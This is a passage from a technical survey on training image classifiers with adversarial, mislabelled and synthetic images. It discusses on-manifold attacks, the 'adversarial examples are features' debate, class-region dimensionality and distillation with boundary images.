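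These results also suggest that most of the short changes lead off the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 independent directions. If the manifold is roughly flat over such short distances, 50 perpendicular directions can have, on average, at most 20/50 of their squared length along it, so at least 60% leads away from it.

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary further from the photographs and made it flatter. The boundary's distance and curvature depended much more on the training method than on the network's design or test accuracy. Two networks can therefore have similar test accuracy but very different boundaries around the same photographs, as we would expect if most of the difference lies off the manifold.

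### A comparison on generated images

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of training image comes from a different task, distinguishing real photographs from generated images. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for this task in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*. Such detectors often recognise images from the generator used in training but miss those from other generators. Zhou and colleagues suspected that their detectors relied on accidental patterns from the random noise a diffusion model starts with.

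Zhou and colleagues fixed the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the text prompt, then changed only the starting noise, which served as the latent code, until a detector of generated images classified the output as real. Many attacks succeeded within about ten steps. The researchers collected six successful images for each of 1,000 prompts and added all 6,000 to the training set with the correct label, "generated". For comparison, they trained on images altered by three kinds of pixel attack, each at three settings.

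The main detector used features from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Some versions retrained only the final layer, while others also used LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to the frozen earlier layers. The table shows average accuracy on images from eight generators, including the one used in training.

| Adversarial images in training | Parts trained | Average accuracy |
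|---|---|---|
| None | Final layer | 79.19% |
| Pixel attacks, nine versions | Final layer and LoRA | 81.76% to 83.49% |
| On-manifold | Final layer | 84.07% |
| On-manifold | All layers | 84.98% |
| On-manifold | Final layer and LoRA | 94.63% |

The rise from 79.19% to 94.63% does not isolate the effect of the on-manifold images, because the 79.19% detector appears to have had only its final layer trained, and the comparison doesn't include a LoRA detector trained without adversarial images. With only the final layer trained, the on-manifold images added about five points. A ResNet-50 detector gained about four points on average, from 70.18% to 74.13%, but its accuracy on images from the generator it had trained on fell from 99.30% to 84.11%.

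The comparison with pixel attacks is fairer because both sides used LoRA. Detectors trained on the on-manifold images scored at least 11 points higher. Both kinds of image had fooled the same original detector, so both had crossed its misplaced boundary, and closeness to that boundary alone can't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that pixel changes add noise the generator can't produce, which may hide the traces a detector should learn. On-manifold images keep those traces, so the detector has to rely on them once the accidental patterns stop working.

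This result may not apply to ordinary image classification. The "manifold" here is everything Stable Diffusion can produce, not the natural-image manifold. If its images differ visibly or statistically from photographs, they are off the natural-image manifold, and the detector is meant to detect those differences. The generator also defines one of the two classes, so its outputs are naturally the best examples of that class. This isn't true for a classifier of dogs and cats, because its generator only approximates photographs of dogs and cats.

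The gain was also uneven across detection tests. On a new collection of images from more recent generators, the best detector averaged 96.78%, compared with 73.54% for the best competing method. Two older detectors scored below 1% on parts of this collection, so those parts probably contain only generated images, in which case scores on them don't measure how often a detector mistakes real photographs for generated ones. On Chameleon, a collection of varied images found online, the detector identified 90.17% of the real images but only 33.93% of the generated ones. The experiment is good evidence that the direction of an alteration matters, but the 11-point lead may be specific to this task.

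### Off-manifold robustness and readable gradients

Off-manifold images can also affect a classifier in a way test accuracy doesn't measure. The gradient of a class score shows which pixel changes would raise it. Displayed as an image, this gradient looks like noise for an ordinary network but resembles parts of an object for many robust networks. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) attribute this resemblance to off-manifold robustness, meaning the network responds less to changes that leave the manifold than to equally large changes along it.

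In this argument, the gradient has one part along the manifold and another at right angles to it. A small change δ to the image changes the score by about the dot product of the gradient and δ. If changes at right angles to the manifold have little effect on the score, the part of the gradient in those directions must be small. The rest lies along the manifold, where changes turn one natural image into another, so people can recognise what the gradient shows.

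In the first version of the two-feature example, natural images vary only in x₁. With weights w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 3, the gradient points 37 degrees away from the manifold. Training on the off-manifold image (0, 5) lowers w₂ to zero, so the gradient then points exactly along the manifold. The classifier no longer responds to x₂ but can still tell the classes apart. If training also removed its response to x₁, the classifier would be completely robust but unable to distinguish the classes.

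Readable gradients give developers a reason to train on off-manifold images even when they don't expect attacks, because such gradients help people see which parts of a picture affect the classifier's answer. They are not evidence that the classifier has become more accurate.

### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues studied the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, rather than the boundary near a photograph. For CIFAR-10, this set contains every possible image to which the network gives the class a probability above 90%. To sample from it, they start with random pixels and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability, clipping pixel values to the permitted range, until the probability passes 90%. This closely resembles Nguyen and colleagues' gradient-ascent method for making fooling images.

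They then estimate the region's dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁ to λ_D of the samples along perpendicular directions:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If three directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 3. If only two directions have any variance, 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction accounts for most of the variation.

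The other method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second-nearest is typically twice as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only about 3.5% farther in 20 dimensions. The number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so it gives only a lower bound on the dimension of the networks' regions.

The average participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for photographs of one class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP's regions were just as spread out, even for a prompt made of random letters.

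Salvatore and colleagues argue that such large regions explain adversarial examples, because any image must be close to a region that fills most of pixel space. In their simplified model, each class is an ellipsoid placed at random. Every dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, on average, to its squared distance from a random image. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

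Even a squared distance of 50 is too far for a standard attack, however. An attacker who can change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels can move the image by a squared distance of at most about 3. The simplified model therefore shows how distance can fall with dimension, but it doesn't produce adversarial examples of the usual size. The measurements on real networks are more convincing, since the squared distance fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions towards zero for the highest.

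Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions, though the most robust still had participation ratios of about 250. Samples from a network with 43.21% robust accuracy still looked like noise, but for one with 71.07%, the search produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

These measurements don't show that a lower dimension causes robustness. Strictly, every region has full dimension, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 90%. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, and it depends partly on the starting noise. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the resulting samples will be spread out almost like the noise itself, so the ratio and the distance are not independent evidence.

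The fixed 90% threshold may also make robust networks' regions look narrower than they are. These networks typically give correctly classified photographs only 60% to 70% confidence, so the threshold excludes many pictures they classify correctly.

### Covering off-manifold space with examples

Even so, the estimates show why a developer can't cover off-manifold space by labeling images one at a time. Suppose each direction in a region had only two values, and covering the region took one image for every combination of them. A region with 20 directions would need about a million images. One with 250 would need a 76-digit number of images, and one with 3,060 would need a 922-digit number. Filling the space is as infeasible here as it was for complement generators, which may be why 19,000 patterns in the extra class did not protect Nguyen and colleagues' digit networks.

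A training image affects more than its own neighbourhood, because the network uses the same weights everywhere. The single point (0, 5) corrected the two-feature classifier across the whole plane. The robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested also reached much lower participation ratios without training on anything close to a full covering. An image's usefulness depends on how far its correction spreads, and images made against the current network have an advantage because they show where it is still wrong.

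Salvatore and colleagues suggest that adding images from diffusion models to adversarial training helps because it brings the network's regions closer to the real data, but they did not test this separately. Their networks came from a leaderboard for robustness to small pixel changes, so the results do not show whether training with an extra class or a uniform label would shrink these regions or only remove the kinds of noise it used.

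## Adversarial images trained on with the wrong label

The strangest of the five labels is the attack's target class. With this label, a dog altered so that a classifier classifies it as a cat becomes a training example of a cat. A 2019 experiment showed that a network trained only on such images can learn to recognise ordinary dogs and cats, although we would expect it to learn nothing useful or to learn that dogs are cats.

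### Training on mislabelled images alone

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran the experiment as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each photograph.
3. Take 100 gradient steps on the pixels towards the target class, keeping the total change below a small limit.
4. Store the altered photograph with the target class as its label.
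5. Train a new network from random starting weights on the stored pairs only.
6. Test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the limit would allow a change of about 2 brightness levels out of 255 per value if the attack spread it evenly.

The target labels come in two versions. In the random version, every class is equally likely, so what people see in a picture tells them almost nothing about its label. In the fixed version, the target is always the next class on the list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". A network could fit this training set perfectly by recognising cats and calling them deer, but it would get every ordinary test image wrong.

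| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than those for Restricted ImageNet. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine, and 118 of the 203 are dogs, so its averages depend heavily on how well a network recognises dogs.

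The networks also reached 55% accuracy with random targets and 44% with fixed targets on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the result doesn't depend on quirks of the original test images. Ilyas and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training because they couldn't use validation images with wrong labels to decide when to stop.

### How wrong labels can teach the right rule

Ilyas and colleagues' explanation depends on two kinds of feature. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is non-robust, like the weak features in the classification task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

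Suppose cats are the positive class and dogs are the negative class. One visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and 1,000 faint features are each 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. An attacker can change each feature by 0.1.

With fixed targets, the attack on a cat image lowers the visible feature from 1 to 0.9 and each faint feature from 0.05 to −0.05, the value for a dog. The image is then labeled "dog" in the training set. Each dog image likewise ends up with a visible feature of −0.9, faint features of 0.05, and the label "cat".

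If a linear classifier starts with zero weights, one training step gives each feature a weight proportional to the average of label times value, which is −0.9 for the visible feature and 0.05 for each faint one. Only the visible feature's weight has the wrong sign. For an ordinary cat, the score is −0.9 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.6, so the classifier correctly labels it "cat". With only 300 faint features, the score would be −0.15, and the classifier would get every ordinary image wrong.

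The result would also have been different if the attack had exploited a quirk of the first network, such as a feature that is zero in all ordinary photographs. The new network could have learned the quirk from the altered images, but this would not have helped it on the test images, which it would have misclassified by relying on the visible feature. The 43.7% accuracy therefore suggests that the perturbations contain patterns also found in ordinary photographs of the target class.

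Two further tests support this reading. Ilyas and colleagues gave the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images the shifted labels, so that "deer" counted as right for a cat. The network trained on fixed targets matched these labels only 16.2% of the time and the true labels 43.7% of the time. They also repeated the experiment with attacks on an adversarially trained network, which rarely gives a different answer after such small changes. Without the fragile patterns, the new network trained on fixed targets learned to call cats "deer". It got only 5.8% of test images right and gave the shifted class for 65.5%.

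### Visible features that leak in

The random version has a flaw, which the two-class example also shows. Half the pictures labelled "cat" are really dogs, so without the attack the visible feature would average zero over them. The attack raises it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog", and a classifier can learn the feature's correct link to the label from this very small difference.

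In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this leakage on CIFAR-10 with ten linear features that small changes provably cannot reverse. A linear classifier using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random version and 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed one. More complex robust features could leak more, so 23.5% is a lower bound. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 network reached 63.3%, so leakage could explain a larger part of its accuracy than the comparison implies. The fixed version is better evidence for non-robust features, although networks trained on it are less accurate.

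The patterns may also be more recognisable to people than the 2019 experiment implied. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that perturbations contain features people can identify, and offers this as a partial explanation of why classifiers can learn from the mislabelled images. A pattern could be too faint to notice in the altered photograph but still be recognisable on its own.

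The definition has another problem, which is that a feature that adds a useful, robust pattern to a useless, fragile one can count as useful and non-robust, because an attacker can reverse the sign of the sum by changing only the useless part. The fixed version makes such features an unlikely explanation of the results. If the attack had changed only useless patterns, the new network would have linked the useful ones to the wrong class and failed on ordinary photographs.

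### Adversarial examples that do not teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can fool a network without supplying anything that another network can learn from. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into an "airplane" might make the picture bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid such clues, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design, f₁ to f₁₀, and looked for a change that minimises

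L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

The first term makes the attacked network f predict the target class. The second makes the other ten networks keep predicting the correct class y, so the change has to exploit something specific to f.

The table compares these images with those from a standard attack. Each attack shown targeted the next class on the list and fooled the original CIFAR-10 network at least 98.6% of the time.

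| Attack and limit | Also fools a newly trained network | New network trained on the images: true class | Shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit per pixel value | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Peculiar to f, limit per pixel value | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limit on total change | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Peculiar to f, limit on total change | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

New networks trained on the peculiar images learned to classify cats as deer, matching the images' labels. Whether a network can learn from an adversarial image labeled with its target class therefore depends on how the image was made.

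The standard attacks also had a weaker effect here than in the original experiment. When the change to each pixel value was limited, the new network gave the shifted class more often than the true one, so the visible content had more influence than the perturbation. When the total change was limited, the rates for the two classes were close. Nakkiran used a smaller network, ten attack steps instead of 100 and, in the last two rows, a limit five times as large, and any of these could explain the difference. The network could still learn from perturbations in the new set-up, but they did not always outweigh the visible content.

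Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorised nearly all of 10,000 images, including the wrong labels, its prediction flipped on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after one epoch, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

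The original team replied to Nakkiran and other critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that faults in a particular network can also cause adversarial examples, and said they had claimed only that useful but fragile features cause some of them. So fixing the faults won't remove the examples that come from those features.

They also pointed out that Nakkiran's result fits one of their own. They had trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target images made against a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Nakkiran's images fall at the low end of this trend, because they don't fool other networks and networks trained on them learn nothing useful. A developer could therefore check whether altered images fool other networks, as an indirect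 test that takes little compute, to estimate whether a network can learn anything from those images with their target labels.

### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations aren't needed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and used it to label the 50,000 training photographs. After discarding every photograph this first network labelled correctly, Wallace trained a new network on the remaining 18,768 unaltered photographs, using the first network's wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

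Wallace considers this an indirect form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they carry information about how that network decides. Unrelated pictures labeled by the network can carry this information too. Wallace had an MNIST network with 99.1% accuracy assign digits to photographs of clothing, so a dress might be labeled an "8". A new network trained only on the clothing with these labels got 91.04% of real digits right, and 94.5% after Wallace matched the clothing's average brightness and contrast to those of MNIST.

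A third test used 32 random points in a square, each with a random label. A small network learned all 32 labels, and Wallace moved the points until the network misclassified them. A second network, trained on the moved points with the first network's wrong answers as labels, matched the first network on 23 of the original 32 points, where guessing would give 16. Random labels have no pattern that could generalise, so the second network could only have copied part of the first one's boundary. A network can therefore copy a boundary without learning useful features, although copying does teach it useful features when the first network is accurate on new images.

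Engstrom and colleagues accept that their networks learn from another network, but say that they learn useful features from it. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse on grass a "frog". A second network that learns "green means frog" from this mistake will do better than chance on real frogs. They add that the effect occurs between networks of different designs, so the second network can't simply be recovering the first one's weights.

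Their strongest point comes from Nakkiran's images, which the attacked network also labelled as the target class. If it were enough for the labels to match a trained network's output, those images should have taught the new network to classify ordinary photographs, but they didn't. Wallace's experiments do show that an attack is unnecessary. Together, the replies suggest that a wrong label teaches something useful when the mistake comes from a pattern that occurs in ordinary images and that other networks can also learn.

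All these tests measure how well a network learns to classify from labels. Li and colleagues (2023) question whether features of this kind are useful for other learning methods. If they aren't, calling them features of the data in general would be misleading, but the accuracies above would still be valid.

### Perturbations as sums of training images

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a mathematical reason why perturbations contain features of a class. A linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, shows the basic idea. Starting from zero, one training step on images x₁ to x_N with labels y₁ to y_N gives the weights, up to a constant factor:

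w = y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N

The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is w. An attack that follows the gradient therefore adds a faint weighted sum of the training images, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. This sum looks like noise because it overlays so many images, but it contains what distinguishes the classes on average.

Suppose there are 100 training images, each of length 1, and any two are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero. Then w has length 10. Choose a random target t_n, +1 or −1, for each image, and move the image by 0.3 along w towards that target. One training step on the altered images with their target labels gives a new classifier:

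w′ = (t₁x₁ + … + t₁₀₀x₁₀₀) + 3w

The first part comes from the photographs and their random labels, and the second from the perturbations, which all add up in the same direction. For an original training image k, the new score is t_k + 3y_k. If the random label was wrong, the score is still 2 in the direction of the correct class, so the classifier gets the image right despite having trained on the wrong label.

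The number of images matters because the second part grows faster than the first. With nine images, the factor of 3 falls to 0.9, and the classifier gets all the mislabelled ones wrong.

The new classifier can disagree with the ordinary one on a new image only if the random part has the opposite sign from the ordinary score and is more than three times as large. Disagreements are therefore most likely near the ordinary decision boundary, where the ordinary score is close to zero.

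In a network with one hidden layer, the perturbation is also a weighted sum of training images, apart from what remains of the random starting weights. This is because training changes each hidden unit's weights only by adding multiples of the training images, and the gradient with respect to the pixels is a weighted sum of the hidden units' weight vectors.

Kumano and colleagues analysed two-layer networks trained on mutually orthogonal samples. They found that several kinds of perturbation keep enough of the class features for a network to generalise, and that the boundary learned from perturbations matches the one from ordinary training in most regions. Their second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), studies networks with a wide hidden layer, trained on two classes with random targets. They keep the last layer fixed and assume gradient flow,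 an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps.

The CIFAR-10 experiment is far from meeting these assumptions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at most 3,072 images could be mutually orthogonal, but the training set has 50,000. The networks were also much deeper and had ten classes.

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) gives a reason for caution about such simple models. In its simplest version, each example is a single number drawn from a bell curve centred on 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. The classifier has one weight and is as accurate as possible whenever that weight is positive. During adversarial training, the attacker may move each number by up to 1.5, so a typical positive example ends up at −0.5 but keeps its positive label. The altered data therefore look mislabelled on average.

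Training still succeeds. With a step size of 0.5 and the simple loss Hayes uses, the average step lowers a positive weight by 0.25. Once the weight is negative, the worst change moves a positive example in the other direction, to 2.5, where its label is right, and the next step raises the weight by 1.25. The weight is therefore positive five-sixths of the time, so training will probably stop at a good classifier. Even when the attacker could move each number by 20, Hayes measured 84.06% test accuracy, compared with a best possible 84.13%.

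Networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed no such tolerance. Hayes's result shows that a linear classifier can learn from apparently mislabelled data for reasons that don't carry over to photographs. It doesn't refute Kumano and colleagues, whose labels come from an attack's target, because Hayes was studying adversarial training with very large changes. The evidence that an image classifier can learn from wrong labels still comes mainly from the experiments on photographs.

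### Starting from noise

In the linear calculation, the photographs contribute only the random part of the result. Noise images should therefore work as well, because independent noise images with so many values are nearly orthogonal. This matters for fooling images, which are not made from photographs.

The closest test is another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They started with Gaussian noise and adjusted it until its features in a trained network's last hidden layer matched those of a CIFAR-10 photograph, then gave the result the photograph's label. They repeated this for every photograph in the training set and trained a new network on these images alone.

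| Starting image | Features matched in | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another photograph | Ordinary network | 87.68% |
| Noise | Ordinary network | 45.60% |
| Another photograph | Adversarially trained network | 85.40% |
| Noise | Adversarially trained network | 84.10% |

The second row is the most relevant to fooling images because its images don't resemble the photographs whose labels they carry. A network trained only on these images still classified 45.6% of ordinary photographs correctly. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that accuracy was lower than in the first row because the images were so unlike the test photographs. In the last row, the adjusted noise resembled the photographs, so the high accuracy is less surprising.

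These images were more than small perturbations added to noise, because the experiment did not require the change to be small. Each image also copied all the last-layer features of one real photograph, which carry much more information than a class name. An evolved pattern only has to score highly for its class, so it may contain less information that a new network can use. There is some reason for optimism, since most of the patterns Nguyen and colleagues evolved on ImageNet also fooled a second network of the same design. But none of the experiments described here trained a network on evolved patterns labelled with the classes they imitate.

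### Telling the two kinds apart

Nakkiran's result leaves open how many ordinary adversarial examples rely on patterns in the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measure this with four extra networks, trained like the attacked one but from different random starting weights. They average the four networks' probabilities for the original image and for the altered one, then divide the distance between the two averages by the typical distance for two unaltered images of the classes involved. A result near 1 means that the attack changed the other networks' average output about as much as replacing the image with one of the other class would. A result near 0 means that the attack exploited a fault peculiar to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

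They checked this distinction by applying the small random crops, rotations, reflections and colour changes that the network had seen in training. The network still gave the target label to 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples, but to only 3.9% of those made by Nakkiran's method, 85.7% of which it now classified correctly. These changes therefore easily disrupt the peculiar faults, while the patterns taken from the data survive them much as a real object would.

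On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, many successful attacks that made very small changes were bugs. When attacks could make larger changes, most used patterns from the data. A developer who wants altered images to be useful for training with their target label should therefore avoid making the smallest change that fools the network. Crawford and colleagues say the two kinds probably form a continuous scale, and that their measure won't work where training runs produce very different networks.

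They also re-examined a training set that Ilyas and colleagues had built to contain only robust features, the one that started from photographs and matched an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set had given 48.2% robust accuracy against a weak attack, compared with 4.49% on the original photographs. In a replication with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that matching a robust network had not filtered out all the non-robust features.

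Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different mechanism. A layer with n units can represent more than n features by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Each feature then slightly activates others. This is harmless when few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 raises "cat" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, without adding anything catlike to the picture.

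They suggest that networks can learn from mislabelled images because the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful features. Their experiments don't test this. In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only the second effect, and only through an indirect measure. A new network would also have to develop similar overlaps, or the combination that represents "cat" in the first network would represent something else in the second. Superposition may explain how a small change has a large effect, but it doesn't yet explain the 43.7% result.

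### Carrying information and adding it

The experiments described in this section don't show that adding mislabelled adversarial images to the original photographs improves a classifier, because none of them trained on both. In the original CIFAR-10 experiment, replacing the photographs with the altered images lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 63.3% or 43.7%.

There is little reason to expect these images to improve a classifier. The attacked network learned from the same photographs with their correct labels, so the perturbations can't contain information about the classes that the original data lacks. They could help only by changing which features the new network relies on, and that change would probably make it less robust.

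In the example with one visible feature and 1,000 faint ones, one training step on the original cats and dogs gives the visible feature a weight of 1 and each faint feature a weight of 0.05. Adding an equal number of altered images with fixed targets changes both weights to 0.1. The classifier still gets ordinary cats and dogs right, but the visible feature now supplies 2% of the score instead of 29%. An attacker can reverse the faint features that supply the rest.

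Altered images can do harm even with the correct label if they replace the originals. Nakkiran points out that the fixed-target result implies a way to sabotage a training set, in which an attacker alters every photograph slightly towards the next class but keeps its correct label. If cat photographs are altered towards deer, for example, the network learns to link faint deer patterns with the label "cat". By the symmetry of the labels, the CIFAR-10 figures from the fixed-target experiment imply that the network would assign 43.7% of ordinary photographs to the previous class and only 16.2% to the correct one. Adversarial training avoids this because it attacks the network again at every step, so any faint pattern the network starts to rely on becomes the next attack's target.

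Mislabelled adversarial images are more likely to be useful to someone who doesn't have the original photographs, or who has far fewer photographs than the attacked network was trained on. The target labels could then provide new information, but so could the attacked network's ordinary outputs, without the misleading visible content.

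## Synthetic images labelled by a network or a program

A network trained on photographs outputs a prediction for every image, including images that people can't label, so a developer can use its predictions to label synthetic training images without human annotators. Training on these labels copies what the network already learned. A program that draws images can also label them by recording which rule it followed, and those labels don't depend on any classifier.

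### Distillation

In distillation, a student network learns from a teacher's outputs. *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses the version that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed in 2015. Its loss is the usual one for mixed targets, −(t₁ log p₁ + … + t_K log p_K), with the teacher's probabilities as t and the student's as p. Both networks divide their scores by a temperature T before applying softmax, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph scores of 6 for dog, 3 for wolf and 0 for cat. At T = 1 the probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%, so the student learns little beyond "dog". At T = 3 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the student also learns that this dog looks more like a wolf than a cat.

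A student can learn from a teacher's labels even when the images don't show anything. Suppose the teacher is a linear classifier with two classes and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights are unknown to the student. The teacher gives the random input (0.5, 0.5) a probability of 92.4%, which means a score of 2.5, and gives (0.5, −1) a probability of 73.1%, which means a score of 1. The equations 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 2.5 and 0.5w₁ − w₂ = 1 have a single solution, w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1, which gives the student the teacher's whole decision boundary. If the teacher had given only the more probable class, the student would have learned only that both scores were above zero.

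A deep network is harder to copy this way. A network with ReLU units computes a function made of many linear pieces, and noise images may fall in different pieces from photographs. All the pieces depend on the same weights, so the teacher's outputs on noise still give some information about its behaviour on photographs, but only experiments can show how much.

### Images moved to the teacher's boundary

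Heo and colleagues reasoned that images close to the teacher's decision boundary should tell the student most about it. For each batch of 256 photographs, their method does the following:

1. Find the photographs that both networks classify correctly. If there are more than 64, keep the 64 on which the networks' probabilities differ most.
2. Draw a target class for each one, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes. If the teacher gives a dog 90% for dog, 8% for cat and 2% for wolf, the target is cat four times out of five.
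3. Compute the lead L, which is the teacher's score for the correct class minus its score for the target. Move the image in the direction that lowers L fastest, by a distance of η(L + ε).
4. Repeat until L turns negative, which means the image has just crossed the boundary. Discard the image if a third class overtakes both or if ten steps aren't enough.
5. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities on the images that crossed, as well as on the photographs.

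The steps shrink as the image nears the boundary, so it doesn't overshoot by much. Heo and colleagues set η to 0.3. If the gradient has length 1, ε is 0.1, and the lead starts at 2, the lead falls to 1.37 after one step, 0.93 after two, and −0.015 after nine. Without ε, the lead would approach zero but never cross it.

Baum and Lang asked people to mark the boundary between two digits, and people did it badly. A teacher network can mark a boundary precisely and as often as needed, but the result is the network's own decision boundary, including its errors.

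The table shows test accuracy averaged over ten runs. The last two rows use reduced versions of ImageNet, at 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset and student | No teacher | Ordinary distillation | With boundary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-8 | 86.02% | 86.66% | 87.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-14 | 89.11% | 89.75% | 90.34% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 90.16% | 90.77% | 91.23% |
| ImageNet 32 × 32, ResNet-8 | 31.94% | 32.43% | 32.69% |
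| TinyImageNet, ResNet-10 | 50.68% | 52.35% | 52.99% |

Adding the boundary images to ordinary distillation gave a consistent but small gain of between 0.26 and 0.66 points. On TinyImageNet, two methods that also copy the teacher's hidden layers did better, at 53.52% and 53.43%.

The controls support the idea that the boundary matters. With ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, replacing the search with random noise gave 86.73% accuracy, barely more than ordinary distillation. Gradient-sign images, which cross the boundary without stopping near it, gave 87.06%. Choosing the target class at random instead of favouring easily confused classes lowered accuracy by 0.24 points. Heo and colleagues also compared the shortest changes that fooled the teacher with those that fooled the student. Ordinary distillation brought the student's changes closer to the teacher's in length but hardly affected their direction,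 whereas the boundary images brought both closer. The boundary images did harm late in training, so the method phases them out by the three-quarter mark.

The gain from boundary images grew when Heo and colleagues cut the student's training photographs from all of CIFAR-10 to 20% of it. Their teacher had trained on the full set, so it could pass on information about photographs the student never saw. But ordinary distillation used the same teacher, and its gain stayed about the same, so the boundary images did transfer more of what the teacher had learned.

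Later methods do without the photographs. *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) describes a common approach of synthesising images on which the teacher and student networks disagree as much as possible. Some of these images are just outliers, so the paper's own loss rewards disagreement only where both networks still predict the same class, which keeps the images near the decision boundary.

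### Crops of a single photograph

In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) trained a student network using only one photograph. They cut a large picture, such as a view of a city, into many patches and rotated, sheared and recoloured them. During training they also blended patches or pasted parts of one into another. The student started from random weights and learned only to match the teacher's probabilities on these patches.

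On CIFAR-10, the student reached 94.14% test accuracy, compared with 95.26% for a student distilled from all 50,000 training photographs. On CIFAR-100, it reached 73.80%, compared with 78.06%. For ImageNet, the teacher was a ResNet-18 with 69.5% accuracy. A ResNet-50 student, larger than its teacher, reached 66.2%, and a wider ResNet-50 reached 69.0%, although almost none of the thousand classes appear in the city picture.

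The patches are outside images, but most are probably close to the natural-image manifold, because they come from a photograph. A better test of off-manifold images is what happened when Asano and Saeed changed the source picture. These are results for a smaller CIFAR student:

| Source picture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.30% | 19.50% |
| Space, from the Hubble telescope | 88.18% | 39.68% |
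| A bridge | 92.24% | 57.87% |
| A city | 93.13% | 64.85% |
| Animals | 93.28% | 66.12% |

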